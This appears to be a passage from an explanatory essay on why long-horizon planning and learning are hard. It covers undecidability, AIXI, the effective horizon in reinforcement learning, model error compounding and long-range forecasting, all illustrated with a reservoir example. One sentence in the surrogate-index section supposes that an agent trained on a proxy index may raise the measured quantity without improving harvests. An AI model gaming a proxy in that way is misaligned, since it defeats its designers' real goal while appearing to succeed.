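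An agent without observations commits to a list of actions. To find out whether any list reaches the goal with probability above 0.9, it could test all lists of one action, then of two, and so on. This search will eventually find such a list if one exists. Otherwise it continues forever, and no general method can determine when the agent should give up.

Madani and colleagues' result also covers discounted rewards, but it matters less in practice there. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that accepts an error of one percent can ignore everything after step 459. The problem then has a finite horizon and is decidable, though the agent may have to consider $2^{459}$ sequences of readings. Without discounting, the agent has no such cut-off, because a harvest in a thousand years counts as much as one this summer.

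Searching only for simple policies reduces the difficulty somewhat. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers partially observed problems with a finite horizon and a limit on policy size. Finding the best small policy belongs to a complexity class between NP and PSPACE, and even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is hard. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) proves a similar result for small-memory policies that must reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. A designer who aims for bounded optimality, meaning the best program for a limited machine, therefore still faces a hard search.

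Dividing control among several agents makes planning even harder. If three operators each run one dam on the same river and see only their local gauge, each must choose a policy that works with the others' policies without knowing what the other operators have seen. Stenseke reports that such problems are NEXP-hard, and problems this hard provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

### AIXI, an agent with unlimited computation

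The planning problems above give the agent the correct odds for every action. Marcus Hutter proposed an ideal agent, AIXI, that starts without them. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and favours the simpler ones, then plans as well as possible given that uncertainty. At step $k$ it chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

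Here $a_i$ is the action at step $i$, $e_i$ is what the agent then perceives, including the reward $r_i$, and $m$ is the last step that counts. The final sum covers every program $q$ that outputs exactly those perceptions when a universal computer $U$ runs it on those actions. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The maximums and sums alternate because, as in the hiker's problem, the agent picks a move for every way the world might respond.

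Suppose only two programs fit the reservoir's records so far. One is 10 bits long and predicts a dry spring. The other predicts a storm and is 13 bits long, so it gets one eighth as much weight. Suppose also that holding water gives a reward of 1 in a dry spring and −10 in a storm, while releasing it gives 0 in either case. The expected reward for holding is then (8 × 1 − 1 × 10)/9, or about −0.22, so AIXI would release the water even though a dry spring is eight times as likely as a storm under its weights.

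No computer, however fast, can run AIXI. Running it requires determining which of infinitely many programs reproduce its history, and some programs compute forever without producing any output. An algorithm that could always distinguish these from slow programs would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. A computer could run all the programs in rotation and add each one's weight when it reproduces the history. The total would rise towards the right value, but there would be no way to tell how close it was. For example, if a 10-bit program had already reproduced the history, an 8-bit program that did so years later would add four times as much weight.

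Hutter also described a computable version limited to programs up to a chosen length, each with a time limit per decision. Each extra bit of length still doubles the computation, and there are more than $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits. AIXI is therefore useful mainly as a definition of what an agent with unlimited computation would do.

Its incomputability comes from considering every computable explanation of the data, not from having an objective defined by outcomes. An agent with an action-based objective, such as doing what a veteran operator would do next, would also be incomputable if it predicted the operator by giving weights to all programs in the same way.

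### What the hardness results leave open

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. If such a machine has to find the best action in every possible problem, the conclusion follows from the undecidability results alone. The implications for an agent with one job are much less clear.

Most of these theorems are about the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time method solves every instance of it (assuming P ≠ NP), but one may still solve the instances that a particular agent meets. For example, the salad problem is easy even with 60 ingredients if they fall into 20 groups of three, flavours interact only within a group, and the groups' values add up. The diner can then choose the best of eight combinations in each group, which takes 160 tastings instead of $2^{60}$. The theorems also describe how computation grows with the size of the problem, so a small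 instance of a hard problem may still be easy. Five ingredients allow only 32 combinations, counting the empty bowl. A polynomial-time method can also be too slow to use, for example if it takes $n^{100}$ steps.

Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of Go and the video game Dota 2, even though many planning problems are provably hard in the worst case. Stenseke attributes such successes partly to the games' simple representation of states and clear rewards. He also points out that theory has not explained why deep learning works as well as it does. Worst-case theorems are therefore a poor guide to how well a trained system will do in a particular domain. But success in Go is only weak evidence of how well such systems would handle rivers or economies, whose hidden variables may not have such convenient structure.

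One could also reply that an agent needs only a good plan, not the best one. Stenseke focuses on exact solutions, partly because accepting an approximation means deciding how close is close enough. A designer can decide this by setting a margin or a baseline, so hardness results for exact solutions don't rule out meeting that standard.

Results about approximation pose a more serious challenge, and *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) is devoted to them. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. A babysitter learns the mood and position of any child she attends to, while the others keep moving and may get into mischief. This is a "restless bandit" problem, and it is PSPACE-hard even to determine whether the best achievable reward is above zero. An algorithm that guaranteed any fixed fraction of the best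 reward would settle that question, so an efficient one almost certainly doesn't exist. But good approximations become possible if the limit on how many children receive attention only has to hold on average over time, so a small change in the designer's requirements can help more than a much faster computer.

### Rules and virtues

Instead of computing consequences each time it acts, an agent could follow rules. It could store the right action for every situation in a table and look it up in one step. This requires finding the right actions and having enough memory to store them. With thirty yes-or-no sensors, the table needs over a billion entries.

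Stenseke finds that more ambitious rules also require a lot of computation. Following the golden rule takes fairly little if the agent checks only its own preferences. If it checks everyone's, choosing between two actions with five preferences for each of 8 billion people takes 80 billion checks, though this number grows only in proportion to the population. It is harder to find the rules that would serve everyone best if everyone followed them. One way to make this precise is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. Reasoning in formal logics of obligation can also be hard, and for one of them, no algorithm can determine for every set of statements whether it is consistent.

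Virtue ethics evaluates an agent's character instead of individual acts. Since people acquire virtues through practice, Stenseke examines the complexity of learning them. Suppose a machine learns to recognise courage from labelled examples by giving each feature of an act a weight and comparing the total with a threshold. If some set of weights fits all the examples, the machine can find one in polynomial time. If the examples are inconsistent, as human judgments of courage surely are, finding the weights that make the fewest errors is NP-hard. How many examples the machine needs is a separate problem.

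Consequentialism is therefore not the only moral theory that is computationally hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) places consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes, with hedonism below both. But consequentialism and deontology don't always require equal computation. Stenseke cites a study by Lindner and colleagues (2020) of how hard it is to decide whether a given plan is morally permissible. Under rule-based principles, the time needed grew in proportion to the length of the problem, while under utilitarianism the problem was PSPACE-complete.

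The verdicts differ largely depending on which part of the work one counts. Checking a plan against a fixed list of forbidden actions is easy, but writing a list that leads to good results may not be. Stenseke argues that fast moral rules get their value from earlier reasoning or learning, from a large stock of moral knowledge, or from optimistic trust that existing rules are good. In the fully observed reservoir, dynamic programming does the earlier reasoning. It produces a table of 300 rules, with one action for each of ten levels on each of 30 days, which an operator can follow without knowing what expected reward is.

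## How much experience does it take to learn what pays off later?

The designer could work out those 300 rules because she already knew the odds of moving from each water level to every other. An agent that doesn't know the odds has to learn them from experience, or learn directly which actions lead to good outcomes. Experience is usually scarcer than computation. For example, testing one thirty-year plan on a real reservoir takes thirty years.

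Sample complexity is the amount of experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Researchers count it in steps or in episodes, where an episode is one complete run of the task.

### A lock with thirty turns

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) works out the worst case for deterministic tasks, where chance plays no part. In this case, only one sequence of actions earns a reward. An example is a lock that opens after thirty correct turns, each left or right, and gives no sign of progress along the way. There are $2^{30}$ possible sequences, and each failed attempt rules out only one.

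A learner therefore has to try about half the sequences to have an even chance of ending up with the right one. With $A$ actions and $T$ steps, the number of steps $N$ that any learning algorithm needs on the hardest such task is at least

$$N \ge T\left(\lceil A^T/2 \rceil - 1\right)$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up, and the learner needs one fewer attempt because it can finish by guessing a sequence it hasn't tried. For two actions and thirty steps, the bound is about 16.1 billion steps, or 44 million years at the reservoir's rate of one step a day.

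The number of turns is only part of the difficulty. Suppose the lock jams at the first wrong turn. It still has thirty turns and gives a reward only for opening, but the learner can now tell from each failure which turn was wrong and, since there are only two directions, which way to turn instead. A careful learner opens this lock within 31 attempts, or 930 steps. It has about thirty distinguishable states, one for each stage of progress. Without the jamming, the lock in effect has a different state for every sequence of turns so far, more than a billion in all.

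The learner has to explore methodically to benefit from this. If it turned the dial at random on every attempt, it would open the jamming lock about once in a billion attempts, the same rate as for the silent lock.

### Long horizons with few states

Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that long tasks are harder to learn even when they have few states, because the number of episodes needed would have to grow in proportion to the horizon. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved them wrong. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and horizon $T$, their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of episodes of order

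$$\frac{S^3A^3\log^2 T}{\varepsilon^3}\,\log\frac{SA}{\varepsilon}\left(S^2A\log\frac{TS}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

"Of order" means up to a constant factor that the formula leaves out. For the reservoir with ten levels, two actions and thirty years of daily choices, the formula gives about ten trillion episodes if we allow an error of 0.1 and a 5 percent risk of failure and take the missing constant to be 1. That is far too many to be practical. The horizon appears only inside logarithms, so doubling it to sixty years adds just a fifth or so to the number.

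Later algorithms need far fewer episodes. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) cites one that needs on the order of $SA/\varepsilon^2 + S^2A/\varepsilon$ episodes, again multiplied by logarithmic factors. For the same reservoir, this expression equals 4,000. At thirty years per episode, that is still 120,000 years of operation, so in practice the agent would need a simulator.

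Wang and colleagues' algorithm saves experience by reusing it. Records of what happened after someone held water at level six help to evaluate every policy that does the same. To test a new policy, the algorithm pieces together runs from recorded transitions, using each transition only once. It collects new data from the real environment only if too many of these runs need a transition that has already been used up. According to the proof, this happens only when the new policy takes some action at some level at least twice as often as the policies already tried. The count for each combination of level and action can rise from zero to one and then double at most 13 times, because a thirty-year episode has only about 11,000 steps. With twenty combinations, the algorithm collects new data at most 280 times, though each time takes many episodes. With a horizon ten times as long, the limit would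 be 340.

The result depends on how Wang and colleagues set up the problem. Rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 per episode, so the permitted error is a share of the total. If all harvests count equally, an error of 0.1 equals three harvests over thirty years and thirty harvests over three hundred years. Wang and colleagues also count episodes instead of steps, and longer episodes contain more steps. The theorem also requires a small number of states, and it does not help with the silent lock.

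The algorithm also replaces experience with a great deal of computation. It evaluates every policy in a set that is certain to contain a nearly optimal one. For the ten-level reservoir, this set can have up to about $10^{1660}$ policies.

Li and colleagues' algorithm needs the same number of episodes however long the task is, if the number of states and actions, the accuracy and the risk are fixed. But the number of episodes grows exponentially with the number of states, and as the fifth power of $1/\varepsilon$. The exponential growth disappears if the agent can restart from any state at any time, as it could in a simulator. Like Wang and colleagues, they assume that the odds stay the same throughout, which would not be true of a river whose climate is changing.

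### When random play is a good guide

Most practical systems explore less methodically. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the most common deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which use neural networks to represent policies or values, explore by acting at random. In the worst case, random exploration needs an amount of experience that grows exponentially with the horizon, yet these algorithms learn many games well. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that this is because the average result of random play is often enough to identify the best action.

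Suppose the lock no longer jams, but at the end of each attempt it shows the number of correct turns made before the first mistake. A learner that makes the remaining turns at random scores almost 2 on average if its first turn is right, and always 0 if it is wrong. One attempt in each direction is enough to find the right first turn. The learner can keep that turn, test each later turn in the same way, and open the lock after 1,800 steps. The score still arrives only at the end of each attempt, so delay alone doesn't make a task hard to learn.

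Laidlaw and colleagues turn this method into a general algorithm called GORP, for Greedy Over Random Policy. At each step, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions $m$ times, completing each episode with random actions. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average return, then moves on to the next step.

Sometimes $k$ has to be larger than 1. In a made-up example, the reservoir agent earns 10 if it holds water today and tomorrow, 0 if it holds today and releases tomorrow, and 6 if it releases today, whatever it does tomorrow. If it acts at random tomorrow, holding today earns 5 on average, so with $k=1$ GORP would release. With $k=2$, it compares pairs of actions and finds the pair that earns 10.

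GORP uses $T^2A^km$ steps in total. The effective horizon combines the depth of search and the number of repetitions in one number:

$$H=\min_k\left(k+\log_A m_k\right)$$

Here $m_k$ is the smallest number of repetitions that gives GORP at least an even chance of returning the best policy. The algorithm then needs $T^2A^H$ steps, so the exponent is $H$ instead of the full horizon $T$. The effective horizon $H$ is roughly the number of steps the algorithm must search before random play is enough to rank the remaining options. The lock that displays a score has an effective horizon of 1. The silent lock has one of about 30, because random play almost never opens it. A thirty-step task with two actions and an effective horizon of 7 needs 115,200 steps. At one choice a day, that takes 315 years instead of 44 million.

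The exploring agent can learn from human examples first instead of starting with random behaviour. If that training taught it to make each turn correctly 90 percent of the time, it would open even the silent lock about once in 24 attempts. Laidlaw and colleagues started an algorithm from a trained policy in 82 tasks, and report that the effective horizon predicted well how much this helped.

### A test on 155 games

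To find out how often random play is a good guide, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 deterministic tasks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen benchmark and 33 on small grid worlds. They mapped every state of every task, tens of millions in some cases, which let them calculate exactly what random play would earn. In 104 tasks, always taking the action with the highest value under random play was optimal.

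They also trained PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, for five million steps on each task.

| Taking the best action under random play | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| is optimal | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| is not optimal | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

PPO solved 77 percent of the tasks in which random play was a reliable guide and 29 percent of the others. The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, for example, have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. PPO learned to play them in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$.

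A bound based on the effective horizon correctly classified 86 percent of the tasks by whether PPO would solve them, with the best cut-off chosen afterwards. The worst-case bound classified 63 percent correctly, hardly better than predicting success every time, which would have been right for the 61 percent that PPO solved.

The measure predicted the effect of reward shaping less accurately. In reward shaping, a designer adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds. Predicted and actual changes in the amount of experience needed correlated at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, another standard algorithm. For DQN, an older measure that leaves out rewards beyond a fixed number of steps had a correlation of 0.70.

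None of the 155 tasks lasts more than 200 steps. Most are games, which people design so that beginners can make some progress, but rivers aren't designed that way. A task's effective horizon is also hard to calculate without a complete map of its states, and a designer who had such a map of the reservoir could compute the best policy directly. The effective horizon is therefore more useful for explaining why learning worked on one task than for predicting whether it will work on a new one.

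### When chance plays a part

Real outcomes also depend on chance. A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added randomness to the same 155 tasks. At each step, the game had a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the chosen one. In more than half of the new versions, always choosing the action with the highest expected return, assuming random play afterward, still got at least 95 percent of the way from the lowest possible return to the highest.

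GORP solved only 26 of these tasks. It learns a fixed list of actions, which is useless once chance puts the agent in a different situation. The follow-up therefore introduces SQIRL, which trains a neural network to predict the result of random play from any state and then looks a few steps ahead. SQIRL solved 69 tasks, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. It solved 85 percent of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. This is good evidence that the deep learning algorithms succeed for reasons similar to SQIRL's, though PPO clearly does something more.

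With chance involved, the effective horizon for a given $k$ becomes

$$k+\log_A\frac{1}{\Delta_k^2}$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the smallest difference, in any situation, between the average result of the best action and that of the next best, when random play follows $k$ steps of search. The total reward is again at most 1. The experience that guarantees success is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta_k^2$, so it grows about a hundredfold when the difference falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

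A thirty-year score makes these differences very small. One day's gate setting might change the total by a ten-thousandth. In that case $1/\Delta_k^2$ is 100 million, and with two actions and $k=1$ the effective horizon is about 28. The agent could safely ignore one such difference, but small mistakes on all 11,000 days can add up to the whole score. The designer can make each choice matter more by letting the agent choose a rule for a whole season instead of a gate setting for a day.

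### Why scarce data favours shorter plans

GORP and PPO learn which actions lead to high reward without modelling the river. An agent can instead estimate how likely each outcome is from its records and plan with those estimates. If it has few records, it may do better by planning less far ahead, even when its designer cares about the distant future.

Suppose the agent has released water at level eight in April only three times, and heavy rain refilled the reservoir each time. Its model now predicts a refill with certainty. This error hardly matters if the agent plans one day ahead, but if it plans a year ahead, it may decide to empty the reservoir every April. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this planner overfitting, because the agent fits its plan to errors in the model.

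Jiang and colleagues proved a bound on the damage in 2015. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor by which the designer judges the agent, and $\gamma'$ the one the agent plans with, which may be smaller. Then, in Arumugam and colleagues' notation slightly simplified, the agent's policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma'}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma')^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_{\gamma'}|}{\delta}}$$

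with probability at least $1-\delta$. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $n$ is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state, and $|\Pi_{\gamma'}|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal under $\gamma'$ for some set of odds.

The first term is the bias, the loss from giving later rewards too little weight. It is zero when $\gamma'=\gamma$. The second term is the estimation error, the loss from planning with inaccurate odds. It shrinks as data accumulates but grows quickly with $\gamma'$, because the model's errors add up over a longer plan. The table shows both effects for $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1.

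| Planning discount factor $\gamma'$ | Bias term | Factor in front of the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 20,000 |

Raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor by 100. The estimation error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the agent would need about 10,000 times as much data to keep the error the same.

The bound is very loose. No policy can earn more than 100 in this example, so a bound of 90 on the loss rules out little. When Arumugam and colleagues applied the bound to random problems with ten states, it was smallest at $\gamma'=0$ with fewer than 50,000 samples, and at the full 0.99 only with more than 900,000. Agents can plan ahead with much less data. In the same kind of problem, Arumugam and colleagues gave agents 5, 10, 20 or 50 recorded runs of ten random actions each. The best discount factors were between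 0 and 0.99 and rose with the number of runs, as Jiang and colleagues had found. The bound correctly implies that more data favors a higher discount factor, but it greatly overstates how much data is needed.

Data from related tasks can replace some of the missing records. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) studied agents that face a series of related tasks. Mixing the average odds across tasks into an agent's own estimates reduced its losses and let it benefit from planning further ahead. A reservoir agent could similarly start from the records of similar rivers.

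Agents can guard against bad estimates in other ways than planning less far ahead. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied temporal-difference learning, a common method that learns a value function by comparing each estimate with the next reward and the next estimate. They proved that lowering the discount factor has exactly the same effect as keeping it and penalising the square of every estimated value, if the designer also rescales the rewards and the size of each update. The weight of the penalty is $(\gamma-\gamma')/2\gamma'$, or 0.05 for a reduction from 0.99 to 0.9. In small grid worlds, an ordinary penalty on large parameters worked about as well as lowering the discount factor. Arumugam and colleagues got similar results from agents that planned as if they would sometimes act at random. So an agent with little data has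 reason to distrust extreme estimates, but it doesn't have to care less about the future.

Amit and colleagues found that a lower discount factor helped most when the agent had little data, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the process moved slowly between parts of the state space. River records cover states unevenly because most describe ordinary water levels. The penalty that Amit and colleagues showed to be equivalent to a lower discount factor doesn't apply to states missing from the data, so a far too optimistic estimate for an unrecorded flood would not be corrected.

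How much an agent loses by planning less far ahead depends on the task. For any task with finitely many states and actions, there is a discount factor above which the best policy no longer changes. For example, if an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 ten steps later, waiting is better for any discount factor above about 0.933, so agents with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9999 make the same choice. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) bound the loss from planning with a discount factor below this threshold. The bound is small if the agent's actions barely influence which state comes next, or if all states are about equally valuable. Their results also suggest that shorter plans suit agents that see only part of the state, such as one that manages a reservoir using only a river gauge.

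### Outcomes that arrive too late

A learner can use an outcome only after it happens. The reservoir's designer would wait thirty years for her first complete score. Running 4,000 reservoirs at once would cut the time needed for 4,000 episodes from 120,000 years to thirty, but she would still have no complete episodes before then.

Researchers who can't wait for a late outcome often use a surrogate, a short-term measurement that predicts it. Doctors, for example, may measure blood pressure after a few months instead of counting strokes after twenty years. One surrogate may miss some of a treatment's effects, so the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several into a single prediction, which they call a surrogate index.

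To build one for the reservoir, the designer needs old records from similar valleys that include both the early measurements and the final outcome. Suppose she measures groundwater and salt in the soil after two years. With made-up numbers, the old records and a new trial of two release policies might look like this:

| Condition of a farm after two years | Good harvests in thirty years, from old records | Share of farms under the current policy | Share of farms under the new policy |
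|---|---|---|---|
| High groundwater and low salt | 26 | 40% | 60% |
| Only one of the two | 20 | 40% | 30% |
| Neither | 12 | 20% | 10% |

The predicted average is 20.8 good harvests under the current policy and 22.8 under the new one. After two years, the designer has an estimate of the thirty-year benefit.

For this estimate to be right, the policy must affect later harvests only through the things she measured. If the new policy also fills the reservoir with silt, and the silt does no harm until year twenty, the groundwater and salt measurements won't show it. Measuring silt would fix this problem, provided the designer thinks of it. The old relationship between the measurements and the harvests must also still hold, and it may not if farmers have since switched to salt-tolerant crops. If she trains an agent to improve the index, the index becomes a proxy objective, and the agent may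 find ways to raise groundwater that do nothing for harvests.

A learned agent's value function also predicts later rewards, but from the state instead of early measurements. A complete state meets the requirement for those measurements exactly, because earlier actions can affect later rewards only through the state. The agent still has to learn accurate values, and it has the same shortage of completed thirty-year outcomes to learn from.

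The designer can test the index on old policies by comparing its predictions with past harvests, but she can't test it on a new policy until that policy's harvests come in. The more a new policy differs from those in the records, the less she can rely on the earlier test. This is a problem for an agent with an outcome objective, because the reason for scoring outcomes was to let it find methods nobody had tried.

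## How far ahead can outcomes be predicted at all?

The designer would not need early measurements as a stand-in for harvests if she could calculate the thirty-year result from the physics of rain, snow and rivers. But the calculation would have to start from today's weather, which nobody can measure exactly.

### How errors grow in a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurements grows roughly exponentially. *Time Evolution of Initial Errors in Lorenz's 05 Chaotic Model* defines the doubling time as the time in which an initial error doubles. If the doubling time is $\tau$, an initial error $e_0$ becomes $e_0 2^{t/\tau}$ after $t$ days. A forecast that is useful until the error reaches $E$ therefore lasts

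$$T=\tau\log_2\frac{E}{e_0}$$

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every 1.5 days, the instruments are off by 0.1 degrees, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 6.4 degrees. The error can double six times before then, so the forecast lasts nine days. With instruments ten times better, the error can double 9.3 times and the forecast lasts 14 days. Each tenfold improvement adds about 3.3 doublings, or five days, however good the instruments already were. For a thirty-year forecast, the initial error would have to be about $10^{2199}$ times smaller than the largest tolerable error.

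These numbers depend on the doubling time. A 1966 computer model of the atmosphere had a doubling time of five days, according to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). At that rate, a tenfold improvement would extend the forecast by 17 days.

The formula holds only while the error is small. Eventually the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a randomly chosen possible state would be, and the error stops growing. The formula may also overstate how much better instruments would extend forecasts. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969 that even infinitesimal errors grow fast enough to limit detailed weather forecasts to about two weeks.

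The 2025 paper gives evidence that the atmosphere may be predictable beyond the two-week limit. Researchers used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of forecasts for past weather, and the adjusted forecasts were skilful for at least 33 days. The improvement was smaller when a different weather model started from the same conditions, so some of the adjustments probably made up for errors in the first model. Nobody can yet use the method to forecast next month's weather, because finding the adjustments requires knowing the weather that followed.

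### Paths and averages

Some features of a process can be predicted even when its detailed path cannot. For example, suppose we take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by four, and repeat. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then 0.54, then 0.99. Errors double at each step on average, so two starting numbers that differ by a millionth produce unrelated sequences after about twenty steps. But almost every starting number leads to a sequence with an average of 0.5 and about 20 percent of its values above 0.9, so we can predict the average of the next ten thousand values even when we cannot predict the fiftieth.

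Weather forecasters similarly have to switch from predicting paths to giving probabilities in every forecast beyond a certain lead time, according to *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction*. That lead time varies because some weather patterns are much more predictable than others.

The reservoir agent can't know whether a storm will arrive on a particular day in year twenty, but it can estimate the risk of a flood over decades. If a ruinous flood has a one percent chance each year, the chance of at least one in thirty years is $1-0.99^{30}$, or 26 percent. Averages can become easier to predict over longer periods. If yearly rainfall typically varies by 20 percent around a known mean, and each year is independent of the others, the thirty-year average typically varies by less than 4 percent.

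A consequentialist objective requires only this kind of prediction, because the odds of each outcome are enough to calculate expected reward. But the odds can change. For example, a new dam upstream could make a century of flood records misleading.

The agent also needs to know how its own choices affect the odds. If a flood in year twenty is equally likely whether or not the agent opens the gates today, the risk of that flood gives it no reason to prefer either choice. Keeping the reservoir nearly full for twenty years does change the odds, so policies can have predictable distant effects even when single actions do not.

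### When a model feeds on its own predictions

A learned world model often predicts one step at a time. To predict a river's water level thirty days ahead, the agent feeds the model's prediction for tomorrow back into it as if it were a measurement, and repeats. If the model underestimates each day's fall by a centimetre, the prediction is 30 centimetres off after thirty days. If the river's dynamics also increase any existing error by 10 percent a day, it is 164 centimetres off. By then the model may be predicting from water levels absent from its training data, where its errors are probably larger.

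The simulation lemma limits how much such errors can distort a predicted reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh (2002). Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, whatever the current state and action. For any fixed policy, the predicted total reward $\hat V$ then differs from the true expected total $V$ by at most

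$$|V-\hat V|\le \epsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

We can prove the bound by replacing the model's odds with the true ones, one step at a time. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) states the lemma as a sum of such one-step errors. After step $h$, the agent can earn at most $H-h$ more, so correcting the odds at that step changes the expected total by at most $\epsilon(H-h)$. Adding these amounts over all steps gives the bound.

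Suppose the reservoir earns one point a day while its main gate works, and each night the gate has one chance in 1,000 of failing permanently. The training data contained no failures, so the model assigns them zero probability, which makes $\epsilon$ 0.001.

| Days | Predicted reward | True expected reward | Error | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 29.6 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 300 | 259 | 41 | 45 |
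| 3,000 | 3,000 | 950 | 2,050 | 4,499 |

When the horizon grows from 30 to 300 days, the bound on the error grows almost a hundredfold. At 3,000 days, the bound exceeds any reward the agent could earn, so it is useless. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a tighter bound, which grows less than proportionally with the model's error.

For thirty years of daily choices, the model's $\epsilon$ must be less than two in a million to guarantee an error below one percent of the largest possible total. An agent that uses the model to choose a policy can lose twice the bound, just as estimation errors counted twice for Russell and Subramanian's learner.

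With discounting, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the horizon (100 steps for $\gamma=0.99$), and the error again grows roughly with its square. According to the survey, this growth is why some researchers run their models for fewer than ten steps at a time.

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead describes the growth as linear in the horizon. The two descriptions are compatible because the largest possible total also grows with the horizon. As a share of that total, the bound grows linearly, from 1.5 percent at 30 days to 15 percent at 300. According to the note, almost no method that learns from single steps can do better in general, and popular model-free methods often do worse when choosing policies, so giving up the world model does not avoid compounding errors.

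The note suggests that practical models often go wrong because their one-step errors are not small in the sense the lemma requires. Suppose a model always predicts one exact water level and is always a millimetre off. That accuracy would satisfy an engineer, but the model gives zero probability to the level that occurs, so $\epsilon$ is 1 and the lemma guarantees nothing.

The lemma also requires accurate odds in the situations the new policy will reach. The survey gives a second version for models that are accurate on average on their training data. This version's bound includes an extra term for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. If operators have always kept the reservoir half full, a model can fit their records well and still be wrong about a nearly full one.

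### Human forecasts over ten and twenty-five years

People also forecast elections, wars and new technologies, usually without simulating every step. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on how accurate such forecasts are at least ten years ahead, but learned little from past forecasting exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to check, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with. That comparison matters because someone who predicts only that the population will keep growing can be right every time without much foresight.

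A footnote in Muehlhauser's review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy contains unpublished results from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance at picking the more likely answer. "Superforecasters", the project's best performers, did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

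How quickly accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead depends partly on how the questions are worded. A commenter in an online discussion of the review *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* gives the example of whether an earthquake will happen by a certain date. If the chance is one in 1,000 each day, a forecaster should say 31 percent a year before the deadline, and 3 percent with thirty days left if there has been no earthquake by then. Her later forecasts will look more accurate, although she is no better at predicting earthquakes.

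*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the missing long-range evidence. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers in 2022.

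They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. They compared people with a baseline that gives every case the same probability, the share of cases in which the event happened. This baseline is demanding because nobody could have known that share in advance.

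| Subject and years ahead | Same probability for every case | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
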